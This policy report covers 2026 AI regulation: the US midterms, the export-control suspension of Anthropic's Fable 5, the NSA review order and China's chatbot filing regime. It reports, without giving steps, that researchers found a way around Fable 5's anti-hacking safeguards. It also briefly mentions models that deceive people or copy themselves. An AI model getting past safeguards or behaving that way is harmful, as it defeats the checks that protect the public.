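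It is less clear how much AI affected the vote. In the same exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But some of these voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than safety. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that AI came closest to being directly on the ballot in local measures about data centres.

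Both sides had well-funded campaign groups. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and is backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. They included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI act. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many had safe seats. It also helped defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's law, in a Democratic primary in June.

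The Democrats' victory does more to protect state laws than to ensure new federal ones. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says federal pre-emption is now far less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have about 55 seats, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67. National Law Review expects bipartisan measures, such as online protections for children and chip export controls, to have the best chance of passing.

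## What happens when export-control law is used to stop an unsafe model?

After repealing the duty to report safety tests, the Trump administration had no law designed for stopping a dangerous model. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop one. The US government had never before used them to pull a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

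### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any power to license them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

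Trump had recently backed away from an earlier proposal for an AI safety order. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the proposal was partly inspired by Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company considered too dangerous for public release.

Anthropic then released two new models. Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations, which could use it to find weaknesses in software. Fable 5, built on Mythos, went to the public with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

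Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around the safeguards. According to press reports relayed in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Amazon's chief executive alerted US officials, the NSA verified the weakness, and Treasury Secretary Bessent and the White House's cyber director then told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model should come off the market.

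Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available.

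Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, so Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it came back first because the government trusted its users.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the behaviour Amazon had reported, and Fable 5 passed any blocked request to an older model. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to impose the licence again if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

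### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and often follows them with public rules. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Commerce backed this letter with a threat of criminal charges.

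The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. The export regulations let BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

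The second ground is a poor fit for an order that covered every foreigner in the world, and neither ground establishes that using a model is an export. When a lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers in the United States work out the answer and send back text, but the weights and source code never leave the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The House also passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which again suggests that BIS lacked it.

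Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has said merely potential access to a technology is not a release. If using a model did count as a release, a foreigner in California could cause an export by using a model hosted in the same state.

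The government had two possible replies. The first is that a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can copy some of its abilities, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the deemed-export rule exempts finished software even though an expert can, with much effort, work back from it to the source code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested the second reply, that some answers are controlled technology because they help people build hacking tools. This argument is more promising, but it supports a control only on dangerous answers, while Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, including its help with recipes and contracts.

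No court decided whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and the company claimed the shutdown threatened its existence. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the Commerce Department can claim the same power again with no ruling against it. BIS at least used a published rule when it restricted rented computing power in November.

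### Passports and safeguards

Officials were worried about a fault in Fable 5's safeguards that was the same for every user, but the order restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied fully and kept selling the unrepaired model to Americans, including criminals. It would also have had to cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access, and foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped with the repair. The order protected Americans from domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not apply it as written.

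A safety statute would normally start with what is wrong with the model. The EU's AI Act is a useful comparison because it also lets a government take a model off the market.

| | The June letter | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Gave no specific details of the concern | The Commission must state its exact grounds |
| Notice | Took effect the same day | The developer gets at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases |
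| Appeal | Congress has exempted export controls from the usual court review of agency decisions | EU courts can review the decision |
| Domestic harm | Covered only foreign users | Covers risks to people in the EU, whoever causes them |

American export law has some procedures of its own, but Lutnick used few of them. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces twelve questions that four House members, two from each party, sent him on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted.

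In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order was a letter that shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, yet it needed less outside scrutiny than an ordinary licence application for one shipment of chips, which BIS shares with the State, Defense and Energy departments.

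The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would treat AI risk as a domestic problem. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft would require independent audits, protect whistleblowers and allow civil penalties. These rules would apply to the developer regardless of its users' nationality.

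### The case for speed

The government's best argument is that it could not wait. Writing a regulation takes months, while a working method for misusing a model can spread in hours. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives an export lawyer's version, which is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He compared what the weakness unlocked to a working cyberweapon.

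Anthropic had also made the danger harder to dismiss. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had called the original Mythos too dangerous for broad release, and that some commentators thought the government had simply taken the company at its word.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every such method, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

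*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed this kind of blocking power, based on third-party assessments and protected against political favouritism. He had reason to worry about favouritism. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

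OpenAI was also affected, though it received a request from the government rather than an order like Anthropic's. It staggered the release of GPT-5.6 as asked and also gave officials the names of the first users.

Outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the weakness, because the NSA's findings are not public. Anthropic's later repair doesn't settle the question, since the company had strong commercial reasons to add a safeguard whether or not the problem was serious. The argument for speed justifies acting on the first day and giving reasons afterwards, but not withholding those reasons from the company that had to make the repair or leaving the order without an end date.

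Rivalry with China does not convincingly explain the order's scope. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while barring the British from the best American models.

### Who does the testing?

The White House planned to discuss the finished testing framework with industry partners on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House still had not published the framework in September, so developers outside the discussions could not know what the government would ask of them.

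The order gives the NSA the senior role in testing and gives CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only a consulting role. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Kessler's testimony suggests a larger role for CAISI. When members of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable 5, he said that CAISI handles such assessments. He did not explain how CAISI's work related to the NSA's reported check of the weakness.

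It makes sense to involve the NSA because it has its own hackers and its staff can handle secret information about foreign attackers, while CAISI is short of money and stable leadership. But the NSA would both set the classified threshold and decide which models meet it, with no one outside the agency to catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to new models. Government agencies would still make the final decisions.

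The NSA also has an interest in the results, so it may not be the best judge of who else should have Mythos. The agency breaks into foreign computer systems and benefits from tools that help it do so. The Next Web reports that it kept using Mythos while the administration opposed wider civilian access to the model.

A developer can legally decline the review, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps. The June letter makes refusal riskier, however. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned Congress that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer avoids the voluntary path. The executive order states only that its own section on testing creates no licensing power. Departments keep their powers under other laws, so Commerce may still send a letter to a company that refuses.

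### Mandatory reviews by the NSA

The American AI Security Act would make the reviews compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. As MeriTalk describes the bill, a review would work like this:

1. Before first releasing a covered model, or releasing a substantially modified one, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release.
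2. The NSA has 30 days, and possibly another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
3. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can release the model.
4. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, a protection Anthropic didn't have in June. But it could also let a dangerous model through if an overworked agency doesn't act in time.

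The bill would improve on the June letter in two other ways. It would apply to all developers of covered models, and a recommendation to repair a model would protect people from American attackers as well as foreign ones. Yet it might not have prevented the Fable 5 episode, because the government had helped test that model before its release and outside researchers found the weakness afterwards. The reviews MeriTalk describes take place before release, so officials who learned of a new weakness a week later might well use an export-control letter again.

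The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Testing returns as a security rule

Pre-deployment testing has returned mainly as a security rule. The executive order covers only hacking abilities, and an intelligence agency decides which models fall under it. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from safety towards security. The 2023 reporting duty also covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The American AI Security Act would bring weapons back into the reviews. Neither the order nor the bill, as described, provides for checking whether a model misleads patients, harms children or discriminates against job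 applicants.

The public still gets some safety from this. A hospital benefits if the NSA finds a dangerous ability before criminals do, and Anthropic's new safeguard works against misuse by both Americans and foreigners. But this protection depends on the hazard also being useful to a foreign enemy. Officials could fit a hacking risk into export law by calling it a "diversion risk", but it would be much harder to do that for a chatbot that gives American teenagers dangerous advice.

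## How does China combine strict political control of AI with promotion?

China, unlike the United States, requires a review of chatbots before the public can use them. Officials look mainly for politically unacceptable answers. Companies that use AI only internally can skip the review, and the government subsidises many of the developers it censors.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, adapted the review from older rules on algorithms. Rules from 2022 gave people rights over the content that apps recommend to them and protected gig workers whose shifts are set by software, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Later rules on deepfakes required watermarks on AI-generated content. Companies also had to report their algorithms to a registry, but had up to ten working days after launch to report recommendation software.

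Chatbots have to pass before launch. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together how this works from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A national standard, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), adds the details of the tests. For a company that has trained its own model, the process typically looks like this:

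1. The company files its algorithm with the old registry, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model itself. The standard lists 31 types of risk and calls for at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31.
3. It sends the authorities a report on these tests, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its instructions to the people who label training data.
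4. It gives officials test accounts. If they dislike the model's answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. After approval, it displays the model's name and filing number to users and labels what the model generates. Since September 2025 the labelling rules have required both a label that people can see and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

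Eight of the 31 risks come under "socialist core values". They include inciting subversion, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also promoting terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 range from violating privacy to giving inaccurate medical information. The company needs at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

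A separate test checks what the model refuses to answer. The company must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political.

An app that simply connects to someone else's approved model only has to register with the local internet regulator. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

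Enforcement has become more visible. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, and failure to file was among its first targets. In the first phase officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, though not all of these had failed to file. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the founder of one companion chatbot, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content the chatbot generated.

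### From the April draft to the July rules

The review is based on the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The CAC had published a much stricter draft in April. The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

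| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Services not offered to the public | No express exemption | Exempt |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must ensure that data is accurate and diverse | Effective measures to improve both |
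| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | Dropped |
| Overuse and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | Dropped |
| Services from abroad | No separate rule | Authorities can take technical measures against services that break Chinese law |

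The July text still required providers to uphold socialist core values, prevent discrimination, and label images and video. It also kept them legally responsible for what their models generate. It added two articles that encourage innovation, shared computing power and access to public data.

The CAC made more than the two substantive concessions that Abiri (2025) counts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*: the end of blanket licensing and the removal of an unrealistic demand for truth. It also gave up its own fines, the retraining deadline and the real-name requirement, although other laws may still require users to identify themselves.

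However, the change to the security assessment made less difference in practice than on paper. A chatbot open to the public can almost by definition influence public opinion, and Bit Wise found that officials interpreted the category broadly, sometimes including products meant for businesses. The July text does not mention test accounts or repeated rounds of testing. One of the lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

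The exemption matters more because organizations don't have to show the CAC a model they use only internally, however dangerous its abilities might be. A bank can give its staff an AI assistant without filing it, and a laboratory can train a powerful model and use it for research, though data protection law still applies to both.

### Paying for what it censors

The State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 that aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The central government had set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025. Local governments give companies vouchers that pay part of their bill for computing power. Shanghai alone announced 600 million yuan in vouchers in July 2025.

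Cities compete to host AI companies and present even the companies' filings as an achievement. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. Foreign companies can take part if they work within the system. Mercedes-Benz got approval for an in-car assistant that runs on a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*.

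Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that China's local governments have played a pivotal part in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy, and that the technology industry increasingly acts as a co-regulator in both China and the United States. For example, the official drafters of China's national standard for chatbots include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, all of which have to meet it.

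Courts have mostly favoured AI businesses. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user's copyright in an image he had made with AI, and such protection makes AI tools more valuable to customers. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, but it awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and did not order the service to remove anything from its training data.

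China has also put off a general AI law. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans both listed a draft, but the 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislation for AI's "healthy development". Developers therefore still have to follow separate rules on algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and data. Having separate rules is confusing, but it lets the CAC change one quickly without reopening the others.

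### Controls aimed at foreigners

China has also built a legal system for economic conflict. *Engineering Competition*, published by Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, lists laws on export controls (2020), retaliation against foreign sanctions (2021) and foreign trade (revised in 2025), among others. These laws give officials wide discretion, so their effect depends on how officials use it.

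Rare earths give China its strongest hold over foreign chipmakers. These metals go into magnets and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. That October it announced much broader rules, which would have applied to some goods made abroad, as US chip controls do. They singled out rare earths for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. Beijing has suspended the October rules under its trade truce with Washington, but it still requires the April licences.

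Since 2020, companies have needed the government's permission to export certain recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. China can also intervene when a foreign company wants to buy a start-up. In January 2026, the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

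The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports described DeepSeek employees handing in their passports. The reported travel limits are instructions to individuals rather than a published rule, so outsiders cannot tell how many people they affect or whether they still apply.

China also restricts what its own companies buy. In September 2025 the CAC banned them from buying Nvidia chips, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The policy has since become more selective, and in 2026 Beijing let in a small share of the H200 chips that Washington had licensed. Restricting purchases protects Chinese chipmakers from competition and reduces China's dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off. But it also slows the AI developers that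 Beijing wants to promote, by leaving them with less computing power.

### Safety rules that tightened

China introduced national rules for human-like AI services, such as virtual friends and partners, on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over if a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. Services with a million registered users need a security assessment, and app stores must check that a service complies before listing it, according to Chambers.

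These rules affected large Chinese companies. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents as the start date approached. In September and October, only one of the 133 services that completed the national filing was human-like, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Like California's law on companion chatbots, the rules protect consumers, and China adopted them despite its rivalry with the United States.

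By contrast, the technical standards have loosened on frontier risks, a change Bit Wise traces in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. A technical document from February 2024 included an instruction for developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. The draft national standard, published three months later, omitted that instruction. None of the 31 risks in the final version covers these dangers either, except perhaps through catch-all phrases such as "endangering national security".

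The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses risks involving weapons and the loss of human control, but it is only advisory. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring of AI risks but does not specify what developers must test.

California's law does not fill this gap for Chinese models sold there. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models were below the law's computing threshold in October 2025.

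### Lenient or costly?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China is strategically lenient. She writes that its AI rules give the public little protection and mainly signal official support to the industry. In a passage that Abiri quotes, she says this leniency may give Chinese companies a "short-term competitive advantage" over American and European ones. She also warns that it could lead to accidents.

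Much of the evidence fits. The CAC softened its 2023 draft within three months and exempted internal use. The national standard is a recommendation, and developers run its tests themselves. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts, because its AI companies compete so fiercely. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to make filing easier and cheaper.

Others see censorship as an expensive burden. Under the standard, a developer must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, update the list every week, and refresh its test questions every month. In 2024 Alibaba asked for looser control of training data and suggested that officials focus on what models produce instead.

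Officials often demand more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, Bit Wise reports. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the process sound difficult. But the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing also suggest that meeting the written standard is not enough.

The number of filings is only a rough measure of the burden. China had approved 64 services by the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and rose to 1,245 over the next ten months. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, according to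 ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

The review has not kept chatbots off the market. But the CAC publishes only successful filings, so these figures do not show how long companies waited or how many gave up. They also count services, not models or companies.

Two scholars disagree about whether the review is registration or licensing. Zhang cites lawyers who describe it as registration, since many companies need only file their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it closer to a licensing regime, because officials withhold their acceptance until a model satisfies them. For chatbots open to the public, the interviews support Sheehan, because a company cannot launch one until an official is satisfied.

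Zhang's argument is therefore strongest for research, internal use and business products, and weakest for consumer chatbots. It is also stronger when China is compared with Europe than with the United States, where a developer can legally release a chatbot without government approval. A Chinese developer has to wait for approval. Any advantage China has comes from leaving developers alone until they offer products to the public and from paying some of their costs.

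It is harder to show that rivalry caused the leniency. Abiri thinks Beijing, like Washington, sacrifices regulation to win a race. President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders in April 2025 to master advanced chips and basic software, but also warned them of AI's "unprecedented risks". Abiri concedes that scholars have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and changes between drafts, because its internal debates are secret. The 2023 concessions could equally reflect ordinary lobbying or a wish for economic growth.

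### Does "security" in China include safety?

China often treats AI safety and security together, partly because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. The national standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements", but CSET translated the word as "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage.

China's legal concept of security is just as broad. The National Security Law of 2015 covers political, economic, technological, financial, cultural, biological and ideological matters, according to Perry World House. Rules that Western governments would treat as consumer protection or anti-discrimination law can therefore count as security rules in China. The chatbot standard, for example, covers bias, privacy and false medical information, which are all safety matters when rules are classified by whom they protect and against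 what.

Political censorship fits neither the safety nor the security category. A user who asks a chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen protests is not a hostile outsider, and an honest answer would not harm them. The rule protects the Communist Party from China's citizens. Zou and Zhang describe the 2023 measures as particularly concerned with "information content safety and security", a phrase that covers both censorship and protection against harmful content. Counting the whole review as a safety rule would make China look much more protective of its public than it is, while counting it all as security would hide the parts that do protect people.

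Apart from political control, China's approach to AI resembles that of the United States more than people often assume. Both countries restrict technology exports and then bargain over the restrictions, leave internal development largely free, and have tightened rules on companion chatbots. They differ most in how they treat chatbots before release.

| Type of rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
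| Technology exports | Licences for advanced chips, with some sales to China allowed since 2025 | Licences for some rare earths and algorithms; wider rare earth controls suspended |
| Buying from the rival | Pentagon bars DeepSeek from its systems | Officials restrict purchases of Nvidia chips |
| Movement of researchers | Visa limits for some Chinese students and researchers | Reported instructions to avoid travel to the US |
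| Cross-border investment | Ban on investing in some Chinese AI companies | Reviews of some foreign acquisitions |
| Review before release | Voluntary, mainly for hacking abilities | Compulsory for public chatbots, mainly for content |
| Political content | No general rule | Strict, with company and government tests |
| Catastrophic risks | State laws, beginning with California's | Non-binding framework |
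| Companion chatbots | State laws | National rules since July 2026 |
| Discrimination | General law; Colorado weakened its AI act | Developers must prevent it and test for it |
| General AI law | None at federal level | Postponed |

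## Why would rivalry favour rules that burden foreign firms?

The United States and China both restrict the technology they sell to each other, while leaving their own developers largely free to build models in private. Rivalry could produce this combination in three ways. A government that wants to stay ahead has reason to slow its rival without slowing its own companies. Companies support rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. Foreign companies also have less political influence than domestic ones.

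Chip controls are a good test of these explanations because they burden Chinese companies but have also cost Nvidia, an American company, billions of dollars.

### Staying ahead

Three weeks before the first chip controls in 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in semiconductors. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said, according to The Wire China. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, put it more bluntly when he opened a hearing in December 2026: "There will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

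A government that thinks this way judges a rule by its effect on the gap between the two countries. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, the upper end of an estimate that US senators cited in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

1. A chip control that delays Chinese developers by three months increases the lead to twelve months.
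2. A safety test that delays American developers by three months reduces it to six.
3. A rule that delays both by three months leaves it at nine.

The government may therefore prefer the chip control even if the test would prevent more harm.

Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. Joseph Grieco expressed it as U = V − k(W − V), as reproduced in Knowt's study notes *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*. U is the agreement's overall value to a state, V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between them. If V is 5, W is 8 and k is 2, then U is 5 − 2 × 3, or −1, so the state turns down an agreement it would gain from because its partner would gain more.

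### Making competitors pay more

A company can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out competitors and may never recover the money. Raising competitors' costs can pay off immediately:

1. A new rule costs the competitors more than it costs the leading company.
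2. The competitors produce less.
3. The leading company raises its price or takes over some of their sales.
4. It comes out ahead if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost.

For example, if a rule adds $1 to the leading company's cost per unit but lets it charge $4 more, the company earns an extra $3 on each unit, even if its competitors stay in business. Salop and Scheffman cite compulsory product standards, which may shut out competitors at almost no cost to the leading company.

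Their paper is about companies in one market, but the reasoning also fits the GAIN AI Act, a bill Congress considered in 2025. The bill would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Both companies would have kept their supply of chips while their Chinese competitors waited. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, opposed the bill.

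The theory fits state safety laws less well. The main duties in California's frontier law apply only to large developers, so a large developer cannot use them to burden a small one. But it might gain an advantage over other large developers if it already did most of what the law requires and they did not.

### Votes and access

Domestic companies have employees and shareholders who vote, and can fund election campaigns. A Chinese company that loses access to American chips has no comparable influence over members of Congress and depends mostly on the Chinese government to bargain for it.

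Companies from allied countries are in a better position. The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict which chipmaking tools foreign firms such as the Dutch company ASML can sell to China. An earlier version would have stopped ASML's employees from servicing certain machines already there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the latest version lets them do so with US permission. But American toolmakers also have Chinese customers, so the change may not be due to Dutch influence.

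American firms are not always spared either. In June 2026, the government used export controls to restrict the models of Anthropic, an American company that had already fallen out with the Pentagon.

### A worked example

The following example is constructed, and its numbers are invented. Let the value of a rule to a government be

S − F + k(R − D)

where S is the harm the rule prevents at home, F is a fixed cost of having any rule, R is the delay to the rival, D is the delay to domestic firms, and k is the weight the government puts on its relative position. The government adopts a rule if its value is above zero. F is 1 for every rule.

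| Rule | S | D | R | Value | Passes when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 2k | k is below 1 |
| Chip control | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2k − 1 | k is above 0.5 |
| Weight security | 1 | 1 | 2 | k | k is above 0 |

A government that does not care about its rival (k = 0) adopts only the safety test. At k = 0.75 it adopts all three rules. At k = 1.5 it keeps the chip control and weight security but drops the test, whose value has fallen to −1. In this example, a government rejects the test only if k is above 1, so some rivalry is compatible with safety rules.

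Now suppose the chip control costs domestic chipmakers so many sales that D rises from 1 to 3.5. The control's value becomes −1 − 0.5k, which is negative at every k. Caring more about the race makes the control less attractive, because it now slows domestic firms more than the rival. If D rises only to 2, k has to be above 1, instead of 0.5, for the control to have a positive value. A government can keep D low by exempting its own companies, as the November 2026 chip rule partly does for recipients headquartered in the United States.

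An accident has the opposite effect on the safety test. If the accident convinces the government that testing would prevent more harm, so that S rises from 3 to 5, the test's value becomes 4 − 2k. A government with a k of 1.5 that had rejected the test would now adopt it.

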